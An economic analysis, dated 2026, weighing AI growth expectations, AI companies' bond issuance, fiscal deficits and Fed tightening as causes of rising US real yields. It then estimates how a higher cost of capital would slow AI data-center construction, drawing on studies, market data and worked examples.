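The 30-year real yield rose by almost 0.9 percentage points between late February and early December 2026, even though yields have tended to fall when companies release new AI models. *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026) dates the rise from the start of the Iran war in late February, which raised oil prices and led investors to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. AI companies were also selling record amounts of bonds, and the federal deficit was close to $2 trillion. The nominal 10-year yield rose by more than a percentage point to above 5%, at one point reaching its highest level in 24 years.

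Economists and investors offer four explanations: expectations of faster growth from AI, AI companies' spending and borrowing, worry about government debt, and tighter monetary policy.

### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations predict higher real yields, but they differ on which years' rates should rise and on what else should happen.

| Explanation | Real yields | Term premium | Break-even inflation | After bad news about AI |
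|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AI growth | Rise, including for distant years | Little change | Little change | Yields fall, including for distant years |
| AI investment and borrowing | Rise, mainly for the next five to ten years | Rises if investors have to hold many more long bonds | Little change or a small rise | Yields fall, mainly for the next five to ten years |
| Government deficits | Rise, including for distant years | Rises | Rises if investors fear the government will inflate its debt away | Yields don't fall, and may rise if tax revenue looks weaker |
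| Central bank tightening | Rise for the next few years | Little change | Steady if investors trust the central bank | Yields fall only if rate increases become less likely |

The explanations overlap, because a building boom that overheats the economy gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. Ma reports that AI spending has helped keep inflation high. The last column is also a less reliable test than it looks, because investors who sell shares in a panic often buy Treasuries, which lowers yields regardless of what raised them.

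### Which years' rates rose

The 2026 rise in the 10-year Treasury yield was almost entirely in real yields, and break-even inflation was only slightly higher on October 16 than at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports the housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three models of the 10-year yield. In all three, higher expected short-term rates are the main reason for much of the rise, but their results for the term premium differ.

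We would expect this if investors thought the Fed would raise rates enough to contain the inflation caused by the war. But faster growth or an investment boom would also raise expected short-term rates, so the models can't separate these causes.

Comparing 10-year and 30-year real yields helps show how long investors expect higher rates to last. In the year to early December 2026, the 10-year real yield rose by 1.06 points and the 30-year by about 0.7. These changes imply that the average real rate for years 11 to 30 rose by about 0.5 points, from 3.0% to 3.5%, or about half as much as the rate for the first ten years.

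Tighter monetary policy can explain part of the rise in the real rate for the first ten years. But a few years of higher short-term rates wouldn't change the rate for years 11 to 30, so something longer-lasting must have raised it, such as faster expected growth, worry about government debt, or a higher term premium for some other reason.

Events in August and September also suggest that tightening isn't the whole explanation. Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution pointed out in *Q&A on the Global Bond Market Sell-Off* (2026) that the 30-year yield was rising in August even as investors expected a softer Fed. His *US Debt is in Worse Shape than you Think* (2026) adds that US economic data had been weaker than forecast for a month, which would normally have pulled long yields down. *Yields Up (Again), Yield Curve Steepening* (Chinn, 2026) reports that by September 28, yields had risen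 at every maturity since the war began and the yield curve was steepening, meaning that long yields were rising relative to short ones. A temporary tightening should flatten the curve instead.

### Fiscal, AI and Fed news from 2020 to 2025

Real rates had already risen a lot before 2026, and Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether news about deficits, AI or monetary policy could explain the rise. They measured changes in the natural rate, r*, instead of in yields, using four models. Each model estimates the average short-term real rate investors expect between five and ten years ahead, based on each day's bond prices. All four subtract an estimate of the term premium, and two also adjust for TIPS being harder to sell than ordinary bonds.

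The four estimates rose by roughly a percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021, mostly between 2021 and 2023. A survey of professional forecasters shows a rise of about the same size.

Christensen and Rudebusch then listed three kinds of news:

- 52 fiscal events, including official cost estimates of new laws, the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 2021 and the 2024 election
- 26 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model
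- the Fed's regular policy meetings

The method adds up the changes in r* from the day before each event to the day after and ignores all other days. If deficits had caused the rise in r*, for example, much of it should have happened around the fiscal events. The method comes from a study by Sebastian Hillenbrand, who found that almost all of the fall in long-term yields from 1989 to 2021 happened around Fed meetings.

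The table gives the change in each estimate, in basis points, from its low to September 30, 2025.

| Data used to estimate r* | All days | Fiscal news | AI releases | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS and ordinary bonds | +96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| TIPS, ordinary bonds and surveys | +147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | +123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, allowing for ease of sale | +100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |
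| Average | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

None of the three kinds of news explains much of the rise. The estimates fell around AI releases and Fed meetings. Fiscal news accounts for 23 basis points, about a fifth of the increase, which is probably too high because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately chose a broad list of events. The fiscal windows also cover about a tenth of all trading days, so a rise spread evenly over time would have put roughly half of those 23 basis points in them by chance. The fiscal effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

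However, r* estimates should mostly miss investors' fear of government debt, because that fear should mostly raise the term premium, which the models remove. The real yield that TIPS imply for years six to ten, which includes the term premium, rose by about 70 basis points in total across the fiscal windows, while the r* estimates rose by only 6 to 31 over the same period. We would expect this difference if deficits mainly raise the term premium. But the 70-point rise isn't statistically significant either, and the ordinary 10-year TIPS yield rose by only 26 basis points.

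The AI result has a similar limit. Investors learn from a model release what AI can do, but they learn little about how much companies will spend on data centers. They are more likely to learn that from earnings reports. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that news about AI and deficits may spread gradually through earnings calls and rumors, which their windows would miss. Their study is therefore decent evidence against the idea that better models raised r* by raising growth expectations, but it doesn't test whether AI investment raised r*.

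Some researchers call the rise in r* a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, because r* seems to have risen in many countries. Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds as trade and finance fragment. Post-pandemic inflation may have made government bonds seem less safe, though another study finds that this explains little of the rise. Investment in cleaner energy may also have raised the demand for savings.

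The study's sample ends five months before the Iran war and before the largest jump in AI spending, so it doesn't show what raised yields in 2026. It does show that real rates were already rising for reasons that none of the usual explanations covers well. Some of those reasons may still have applied in 2026.

### Days when AI companies sold bonds

By the spring of 2026, analysts were blaming AI borrowing for part of the rise in Treasury yields. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that AI borrowing, inflation fears and changing expectations about the Fed had all contributed to a sell-off in May that took the 30-year yield to its highest level since 2007.

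TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* describes two ways that tech companies' bond sales could lower the price of long Treasuries and so raise their yields. When Amazon or Alphabet sells $5 billion or $6 billion of 30-year bonds, it competes with the Treasury for money from pension funds and insurers, which need long bonds to match their long-term liabilities. Other buyers of these bonds want the extra interest a company pays but don't want to lose money if yields rise, so they sell Treasuries as a hedge.

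Economists at AMRO, a research organization that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, tested this on 14 bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. They left out two announcements that came on the same day as major economic data. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) gives the average extra rise on announcement days, compared with other days:

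| Measure | Extra rise on announcement days |
|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield | 3.8 basis points |
| Real yield | 3.1 basis points |
| Term premium | 2.5 basis points |
| Break-even inflation | Not significant |
| Expected short-term rates | Not significant |

This closely matches the predictions for AI borrowing. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the 10-year yield moves by 6 basis points on a typical day, the average of 14 random days would usually be within about 1.6 basis points of normal.

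AMRO's results could still exaggerate the effect. Companies prefer to sell bonds on days when investors are keen to take risks, and investors may be selling Treasuries on those days anyway. But investors often know that a big sale is coming, so some of the effect may appear before the announcement, and the calculation would miss it.

The AMRO economists mention research by the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that the effect of bond sales on yields is short-lived. That would make sense if part of the effect comes from hedging, because investors can buy the Treasuries back once they have sold the new bonds on. Bond sales would then explain some of the days when Treasuries fell, but very little of a rise in yields that lasted nine months. If each of the 14 sales had instead raised the real yield permanently, together they would have added 43 basis points since January 2023.

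The size of AI borrowing also suggests that it played a limited role. According to Newsroom America, the five companies sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth of what the Treasury raised in 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) summarizes a similar comparison by the *Financial Times* blog Alphaville, which used the supply of duration, a measure that gives longer bonds more weight. The technology companies accounted for about half of the increase in that supply from the year before. But the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market, and Alphaville concluded that AI borrowing was too small to explain the rise in yields.

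These figures leave out data centers that companies pay for from their profits, so AI investment could raise rates more than AI bonds do.

### Brooks's case for deficits

*Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares saving with investment for households, financial firms, other companies and the government. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, non-financial companies went from being net savers to net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing equaled all US borrowing from abroad. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still net savers, and the government was using up the savings of everyone else. Brooks concludes that the data point "overwhelmingly" to the budget deficit.

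Brooks's comparison shows that the deficit is a larger drain on savings than AI is. That helps explain why real rates are high, but not why they rose in 2026. Suppose companies save $100 billion more than they invest and lend the difference to the government. If they then spend another $60 billion on data centers, they are still net savers, but the government has to borrow that $60 billion elsewhere and interest rates rise. Explaining the rise therefore depends on how companies' net saving changed, but his data stop just as yields were starting to climb.

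AI investment grew more than the deficit did. According to Ma, the federal deficit widened from $1.78 trillion in fiscal 2025 to $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026. Because the economy also grew, the increase was only about 0.3% of GDP. Investment by the five largest technology companies was on course to rise by more than 1% of GDP in 2026, though some of that money went abroad.

Past estimates also suggest that a deficit increase of this size would have little effect on real yields. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 study in which each extra 1% of GDP in projected deficits raised long-term real rates by about 25 basis points. A more recent survey puts the effect at 1 to 6 basis points. Even using the highest figure, the 2026 increase would raise real rates by less than 8 basis points. Deficits could explain the whole rise in the 30-year real yield since February only if investors expected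 them to be about 3.5% of GDP larger than before, year after year.

Brooks's explanation therefore depends on investors becoming more worried about debt that already existed. This is possible, because investors might tolerate a growing debt for years and then start to demand a higher yield without major news. Ma reports that net interest payments reached $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026, about 3.2% of GDP and the highest share on record.

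The best evidence for such a change comes from other countries. *The Global Debt Shock* (Brooks, 2026) compares the rise in each country's 10-year yield with the international average. By September, yields had risen most in Britain, France, Japan, Italy, Greece and the United States, and least in Switzerland, Norway, Sweden, New Zealand and Australia. The first group has much more government debt. Brooks argues that faster growth would have raised yields evenly across countries. Investors also reacted directly to fiscal news. Japanese long-term yields jumped in January after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she was finished with "excessive" austerity.

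This is good evidence that debt affected which countries' yields rose most. But Brooks measures each country against the average, so his comparison can't explain why the average rose. A worldwide shortage of savings caused by AI investment would raise yields everywhere, whether or not investors also demanded extra yield from indebted governments. The war also complicates the comparison. Norway and Australia export energy, while Britain, France, Japan and Italy import it, so higher oil prices hurt the indebted countries more. The United States exports energy and still had one of the larger rises, which supports Brooks's explanation, but it also has the largest AI boom.

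### The case for faster growth

Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, offers a more optimistic explanation, that bond investors "might be sniffing out a little bit of a better productivity cycle" (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). He thinks this possibility gets too little attention, and he also thinks AI companies' bonds are adding to the supply of long-term debt.

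Under the Ramsey rule with an aversion of 1, a half-point increase in expected growth would raise real rates by half a percentage point, enough to match the rise for years 11 to 30. Such an increase would considerably change the outlook for the US economy, but it is far smaller than the one transformative AI would bring.

Share prices don't fit well with the idea that AI raised yields by raising growth expectations. When Manoukian spoke in late August, semiconductor shares had fallen more than 20%, while long-term yields were near their highest in almost two decades. If investors were becoming more confident about AI, we would expect chip shares to rise. They could fall for other reasons, such as more competition or lower profit margins, and higher yields reduce the present value of future profits. But yields also rose in France and Italy, and growth expectations can explain that only if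 American growth raised rates worldwide.

### The October and November sell-offs

Two falls in AI shares in the autumn gave economists a chance to see how yields react to bad news about AI.

On October 15, the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10% and the 30-year by 10 to 5.43%, even though two inflation reports were higher than forecast (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). That week, the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had also estimated that AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. Yardeni thinks investors were lowering their growth forecasts because the AI boom might slow, and takes this as support for his view that strong growth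 had pushed yields up earlier in the year.

The fall in yields is hard to explain if deficits alone had raised them, since nothing had happened to make the government's finances look better. Rates for distant years also fell. If the 30-year yield fell by 10 basis points and the 10-year by 9, the average rate for years 11 to 30 must have fallen by about 10.5. A short delay in building data centers wouldn't lower rates that far ahead.

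But investors looking for safety could have caused much of the fall. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) reports that the term premium eased that week as investors moved from technology shares into bonds. We would also expect a lower term premium if investors thought AI companies would sell fewer long-term bonds. Yardeni's explanation would be more convincing if expected short-term rates had fallen. The 2-year yield declined only slightly, though the high inflation figures may have held it up.

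The November AI sell-off followed the US midterm elections, when investors worried about tighter permits and regulations for data centers. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) calls the sell-off a perfect natural experiment. He argues that long yields should have fallen during it if AI had been pushing them up, and that they did not fall.

Brooks's main evidence is the interest rate that bond prices imply for the ten years starting ten years from now. The 2-year and 10-year yields fell that week, but this rate didn't. He concludes that fear of government debt, not AI, is keeping long-term rates high.

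His result is evidence against the idea that expected AI growth had raised distant rates. It is much weaker evidence about AI investment, because we would expect the same pattern of a falling 10-year yield and a steady distant rate if a building boom had been raising rates temporarily.

Brooks also looks at the November 6 jobs report, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 70,000. The 2-year yield rose by 5 basis points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. He thinks it should have risen less than usual if US growth depended on AI. One day's move in a 2-year yield is very little evidence that growth doesn't depend on AI, because investors could have believed both that AI spending would slow and that a strong job market would lead the Fed to raise rates again.

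The experiment also wasn't clean, because the same election could have changed investors' expectations about taxes and government spending. Bad news about AI could also make the government's debt look riskier by lowering expected tax revenue. That would tend to raise the distant rate while lower growth expectations reduced it, leaving it unchanged.

Distant rates fell in the October 15 sell-off but not in the one in the first week of November, so the two sell-offs seem to conflict as evidence. The longer record somewhat supports Brooks. On December 3, the 30-year Treasury yield was 5.42%, almost exactly where it had ended on October 15. If optimism about AI had been the main reason yields were high, two sell-offs should have lowered them for more than a few weeks.

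### How much each explanation can claim

Nobody has published a full breakdown of the 2026 rise, but the estimates above give rough limits. The table covers the year to early December 2026. The tightening estimate is based on the assumption that investors came to expect real short-term rates 1 to 2 points higher for three years. The Fed had already raised rates in September, and markets were pricing in another 0.78 points of increases by mid-2027. The AI investment estimate is based on the assumptions that extra spending equals 1.2% of GDP for five years and that each one-point rise in rates frees up savings worth 1% to 3% of GDP.

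| Explanation | Effect on 10-year real yield | Effect on 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank tightening | 0.3 to 0.6 points | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| AI investment | 0.2 to 0.6 points | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Increase in the deficit | Less than 0.1 points | Less than 0.1 points |
| Actual rise | 1.06 points | About 0.7 points |

Fed tightening and AI investment could together explain most or all of the rise in the 10-year real yield. Their effects partly overlap, because AI spending is one reason the Fed has had to raise rates. The estimate for AI investment is also too high if foreign savers supply much of the money, in which case the effect on the 10-year yield would be closer to 0.1 percentage points.

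Between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points of the rise in the 30-year real yield remain unexplained. Growing fear of government debt is the best-supported explanation, because yields rose most in indebted countries and the distant rate held steady in November. The evidence for it is still weak, since the models differ on whether the term premium rose at all. The unknown forces that raised r* before 2026 may also have contributed.

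Expected AI growth has the least support as a main cause, but nobody can rule it out. By the earlier formula, the yield on a 30-year bond would rise by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points if investors began to see a 6% to 14% chance of explosive growth starting in ten years, which would be enough to account for all of the remaining rise.

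## How much a higher cost of capital slows building

Real yields rose by about a percentage point in the year to December 2026, while AI companies kept building at a record pace. Matt King forecasts that real yields will rise until they choke off the borrowing that pushes them up. According to Robertson, he expects them to start hurting as the big technology companies use up their cash and turn to credit. The best argument for his view is that AI companies must pay for chips and power plants years before anyone knows what these will earn, and in the meantime they depend on lenders who can refuse them.

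The best argument that a higher cost of capital won't slow AI building is that AI may be too profitable. A company that expects $60 a year from each $100 of chips will buy them whether its capital costs 6% or 9%. Expensive capital would then stop the building of houses and ordinary factories instead of data centers. Whether it mainly stops data centers or other construction depends partly on how much of a data center's yearly cost is the cost of capital.

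### The yearly cost of a chip and of a building

The user cost of a machine or building is what it costs to have it for a year:

user cost = price × (cost of capital + share of value lost in the year)

Suppose an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year, while a building or power plant loses 4%. If the real cost of capital rises from 6% to 9%, the yearly cost of each $100 invested changes like this:

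| Asset | User cost at 6% | User cost at 9% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $36 | $39 | 8% |
| Building or power plant | $10 | $13 | 30% |

The owner pays an extra $3 whether the asset is chips or a power plant. But chips go out of date quickly, so most of their yearly cost is lost value, which has little to do with interest rates. A power plant lasts for decades, so most of its yearly cost is the return that lenders and shareholders want.

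Other changes can easily matter more to a chip buyer than a higher cost of capital. If chipmakers raise their prices by 10%, the user cost rises by 10%. If chips lose 40% of their value each year instead of 30%, it rises by 28%. Faster obsolescence is a real possibility. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips generate text at about a tenth of the cost of the previous generation, and owners of the older chips have to compete with that.

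A data center needs both chips and long-lived assets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, Nscale plans a campus in West Virginia for Anthropic, with its own power plant, that will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. If the chips lose 30% of their value a year and everything else loses 4%, the campus costs $19.3 billion a year at a 6% cost of capital and $21.5 billion at 9%. To cover the difference, its owner would have to charge about 11% more for computing, or a little less if we count electricity and staff. A one-point rise in the cost of capital, similar to the rise in real yields in 2026, would add less than 4%.

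### How much companies cut back

Economists measure the response with an elasticity, here the percentage by which companies reduce the capital they want when its user cost rises by 1%. Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard, who reviewed the research in 2002, put it between 0.5 and 1. Robert Chirinko, Steven Fazzari and Andrew Meyer had found only about 0.25 in a 1999 study of individual American companies. If the cost of capital rises from 6% to 9%, these estimates imply the following reductions:

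| Elasticity | Chips | Buildings and power plants | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 23% | 10% |

A reduction of 5% to 10% is small for an industry that grows so fast. If the stock of AI equipment would otherwise grow by 50% a year, the reduction would delay its growth by about six weeks to three months. For companies to want 25% less equipment, the cost of capital would have to rise from 6% to 15% if the elasticity is 1, or to 27% if it is 0.5.

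When a higher cost of capital reduces the stock of buildings a company wants, new construction falls by a larger percentage than the stock does. Suppose a company has $100 million of buildings and wants $150 million next year. It would spend $54 million, including $4 million to replace what wears out. If higher rates make it want 12% less, it needs only about $132 million of buildings and spends $36 million, a third less than planned. A company with the same plans for chips would spend $80 million, including $30 million for replacements. The same rise in rates would make it want 4% less, cutting its spending to $74 million. Builders and makers of power equipment would therefore notice higher rates well before Nvidia did.

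The elasticities come from ordinary companies, and much of the research relies on tax changes rather than interest rates. The estimates may be too high for a rise in rates that companies expect to be temporary, and too low for young companies that depend on outside money, because a lender who refuses a loan stops the whole project.

Large companies often ignore changes in the cost of capital for years. They choose projects with a hurdle rate, the lowest return they will accept. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected hurdle rates and companies' own estimates of their cost of capital from conference calls with analysts. They have about 7,000 observations for 3,000 companies in 20 countries. Most companies revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year but change their hurdle rate less than once every five years. When the cost of capital changes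 by one point, companies move the hurdle rate by an average of 0.25 points, or by about 0.6 points when the observations are at least twelve years apart.

Hurdle rates are also about 3 points higher than the cost of capital, on average. A company with a cost of capital of 6% might use a hurdle rate of 9%. If its cost of capital rose to 9%, it would typically raise the hurdle rate to only 9.75%. It would then require $100 of chips to earn $39.75 a year instead of $39, an increase of 2%. For a building, the increase would be 6%.

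Gormsen and Huber find that a company that raises its hurdle rate invests less the following year, by about as much as standard theory predicts.

Executives report something similar. In 2012, the Federal Reserve economists Steve Sharpe and Gustavo Suarez analyzed answers from more than 500 chief financial officers. Most said that lower interest rates wouldn't change their investment plans, and they expected to react only slightly more to higher rates. Many explained that they had plenty of cash or that rates were already low.

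Those reasons are much weaker for AI companies in 2026. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's October article *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in, so they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. A company that builds with its own profits can keep a fixed hurdle rate and ignore the bond market, but one that borrows also has to satisfy lenders, who set a new interest rate for each loan. This supports King's point about timing, though Alphabet and Meta could still cut dividends and share buybacks before they cut data centers.

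### Factories that build copies of themselves

Returns on capital could one day be far higher than any interest rate lenders charge. The clearest example is capital that reproduces itself, such as a robot factory whose robots build a second factory. If the owner reinvests everything and the stock of factories doubles in T years, the stock earns a continuously compounded return of 0.69/T a year. In the table, the owner has borrowed the full value of the factories at a real rate of 7% and reinvests what is left after interest.

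| Time to double without interest | Yearly return | Left after 7% interest | Time to double after interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | Nothing | Never |
| 5 years | 14% | 7% | 10 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 62% | 13 months |

A real interest rate of 7% stops growth in the number of factories that would otherwise double every ten years, and halves the growth rate of those that would double every five. It hardly affects factories that would double every year. Even at a real rate of 20%, their number would double in about 17 months.

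Owners of factories that double every year would outbid almost everyone else for steel, electricity and loans, which would drive up rates for the rest of the economy. The Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 31% when growth is 30%, and these owners could easily pay that. Very high real rates and explosive growth can therefore exist together. By then, a high rate would be a sign of the boom and would do little to slow it.

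Actual factories would earn less than this, because they would still need land, metals and permits, and the price of their output would fall as more of them were built. As with the robots in the earlier example, the first ones would be the hardest to pay for.

Suppose the first factory takes ten years to build a copy of itself, and each doubling in the number of factories makes them 20% cheaper to build. After ten doublings, a factory needs about 13 months to build a copy of itself. If the owners pay for growth entirely out of earnings, those ten doublings take 45 years, and the first three alone take 24. If outside investors pay to double the number every year, the same ten doublings take ten years.

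Those investors would need the most patience at the start, when returns were lowest. The first factory earns 7%, and those built after one doubling earn almost 9%. All of them are profitable at a real rate of 3%, but at 9% each loses money, and an investor would pay for them only in the hope of later profits, which competitors who had copied the design might take. A high real rate could therefore delay an industrial explosion by many years, even though it couldn't stop one that was already under way.

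Today's data centers are closer to the early factories. Customers are paying for AI, but nobody has shown that they will pay enough to cover the cost of everything now under construction. So the cost of capital could matter most in the first years, even if AI eventually earns the enormous returns some people expect.

### What lenders charged AI companies in 2026

By autumn 2026, lenders were charging strong and weak AI borrowers very different rates. The table draws on MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) and *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026), GlobalCapital's *Data center ABS may not be easy as first thought* (2026), Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026), and the credit news service Octus. Rating agencies call debt investment grade when they think default is unlikely, and investors call lower-rated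 debt junk.

| Borrower | Yield | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade companies outside AI | 0.77 points above Treasuries | November | MarketWatch |
| Investment-grade AI companies | 1.48 points above Treasuries | November | MarketWatch |
| QTS, investment-grade bonds for one data center | 7.23% | August | GlobalCapital |
| CoreWeave, planned loan backed by customer contracts | 7% to 7.5% | November | Dina |
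| Applied Digital, junk bond backed by a lease to Meta or Amazon | About 7.5% to 8% (early talks) | September | Octus |
| US junk bonds on average | 8.13% | October | MarketWatch |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | More than 15% | October | MarketWatch |

With the 10-year Treasury yield a little above 5%, a typical investment-grade AI company paid roughly 6.5% to borrow, only about 0.7 percentage points more than similar companies outside AI. The gap is new for the largest technology companies, which used to pay less than most. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) dates the rise in many of their spreads to the autumn of 2025, when they began to borrow much more.

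CoreWeave shows how quickly a weaker borrower can lose access to cheap credit. In April it sold bonds paying 9.75%, and by October 14 they had dropped to 81 cents on the dollar. Two days later, Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quoted a Reuters report that put the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default at about 12% of the insured amount per year.

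CoreWeave's yield rose by more than 5 percentage points in six months, while Treasury yields rose by only about one point over the whole year, so higher safe rates explain little of the increase. Most of it came from fear that the company wouldn't repay. King's forecast is about safe real yields, so CoreWeave's trouble isn't good evidence for it. Rising Treasury yields do, however, make any heavily indebted company harder to rescue.

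CoreWeave's accounts show why lenders were worried. In the third quarter it earned $207 million from operations and paid $846 million in interest. It owed about $46.9 billion, which implies an average interest rate of roughly 7%. If it had to refinance all of that debt at 15%, it would pay almost $1.8 billion in interest a quarter, about half of its revenue. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many such companies borrow for short periods, "but you can't refinance it at 15%".

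CoreWeave raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $37 billion and $39 billion, according to Dina, even though its bonds yielded 15%. In November its finance chief said it wouldn't issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". It planned instead to borrow against customer contracts at about half the rate on its junk bonds, and expected $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. Customers who pay in advance are in effect lending to CoreWeave. As long as they want the computing power badly enough, the company can raise money without selling bonds at 15%.

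Other weaker borrowers found lenders. Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion of investment-grade loans in August. In April, a $5.7 billion junk bond for two data centers in Indiana attracted orders for more than three times that amount, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026). Investors had become more cautious by October, but James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that they would still finance projects far from completion for a higher return.

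Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, up from the $296 billion they had sold by early November 2026, though it thinks some will find this much easier than others. If that forecast is right, the squeeze King describes on the strongest borrowers won't come before 2028.

### Projects that ran short of money

Many data center projects failed in 2026, but few failed only because they lacked finance. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, cites a *Financial Times* report that 47 large US projects had collapsed by October. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), describing the same report, says the 47 include projects that were only delayed or that regulators refused to approve. Power shortages, permits and funding all contributed, but the total doesn't show how much each mattered.

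Several of the best-known delays and cancellations have little to do with interest rates. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* links local opposition to the $130 billion of projects that developers delayed or cancelled in the first quarter. *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (Collins, 2026) reports that the developer did so after failing to win customers, including Google. Analysts at Bernstein think only about 35% of planned US facilities are feasible. If they are right, developers would have dropped many of these plans at any interest rate.

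The clearest refusals by lenders came in the small Nordic market for junk bonds. PolarDC raised €800 million there in May at 6 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to the credit news service 9fin. Two similar bond sales then failed. Prime Data Centers cut a planned bond from $600 million to $500 million and still had to shelve it when investors disliked the terms. Days later, Pure Data Centres gave up on a €1 billion bond, as Bloomberg's *AI Borrowers Are Pushing a Niche Credit Market to Its Limits* reports. But Pure turned to banks, which offered better terms, and Prime may try again, so the failed bond sales did not necessarily stop the data centers.

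Companies also had trouble selling shares. SoftBank's SB Energy and the Australian company Firmus postponed or shelved plans to list on the stock market. If Nscale can't finance its campus in West Virginia or misses its deadline, Anthropic may be able to cancel their $45 billion contract, which would be a much larger loss than any the high cost of capital has caused so far.

The most prominent cancellation has several possible causes. Oracle and OpenAI had discussed expanding their data center in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says the talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs before they collapsed. Tom's Hardware also reports that power for the expansion was about a year away, by which time better chips would be available. OpenAI said it had put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Oracle disputed the reports.

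Nvidia then paid Crusoe, the site's developer, a $150 million deposit and helped it look for another tenant. Meta considered taking the space. If a richer company takes over a site that a poorer one can't finance, the cost of capital changes who builds the data center and may delay it, but doesn't prevent it.

These cases give little evidence that a shortage of money had reduced total AI construction by the end of 2026. But they probably understate its effect, because companies rarely announce that they would have built something if rates had been lower. It would be better to compare the number of projects developers start with the number they would have started at 2025 rates, but nobody has a good estimate of the second number.

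### Who gives way first

Higher rates are likely to slow homebuilding before they slow AI construction. A house lasts even longer than a power plant, so most of its yearly cost is interest and forgone returns. A $400,000 mortgage over thirty years costs about $2,400 a month at 6% and $3,220 at 9%, an increase of 34%. A data center's owner can hope to charge customers 11% more for computing, but most homebuyers can't expect their income to rise with their mortgage payment. Homebuilding has shrunk as a share of the US economy since 2018, and higher rates would make a recovery harder.

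Higher capital costs next hurt AI companies that depend on junk bonds, and some may fail before housing falls much further. PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui says higher yields are testing weaker borrowers, debt-heavy AI financing and real estate. Companies that own long-lived assets are also exposed. South (2026), in *The AI Debt Boom Is Helping Push Everyone's Cost of Capital Higher*, names the data-center landlord Digital Realty and the power producer Constellation Energy. South writes for an investment site and does not estimate the damage, but the user-cost arithmetic also implies that both businesses are exposed.

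The strongest companies will hold out much longer. Nvidia's free cash flow was $96.6 billion in its last full financial year, and it has very little debt. When weaker companies give up sites, chips or electricity contracts, stronger ones can buy them cheaply. Higher rates could therefore concentrate AI in fewer hands without slowing it much. Some executives already expect the number of small companies that rent out AI computing to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten, according to iNews24.

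Governments are the borrowers least likely to cut back when bond yields rise. They rarely cancel pensions or defense contracts in response, and higher rates affect their budgets slowly. The financial adviser Blaine Townsend writes in Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* that the US government already spends more on interest than on defense. That may eventually force it to raise taxes or cut spending. For now, it borrows more to pay the interest, which keeps yields high for everyone else.

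A weakness in King's forecast is that the federal government borrows regardless of the rate, and the biggest AI companies expect returns far above it. Yields might have to rise a long way before either cut back, and that rise would badly hurt other borrowers first.

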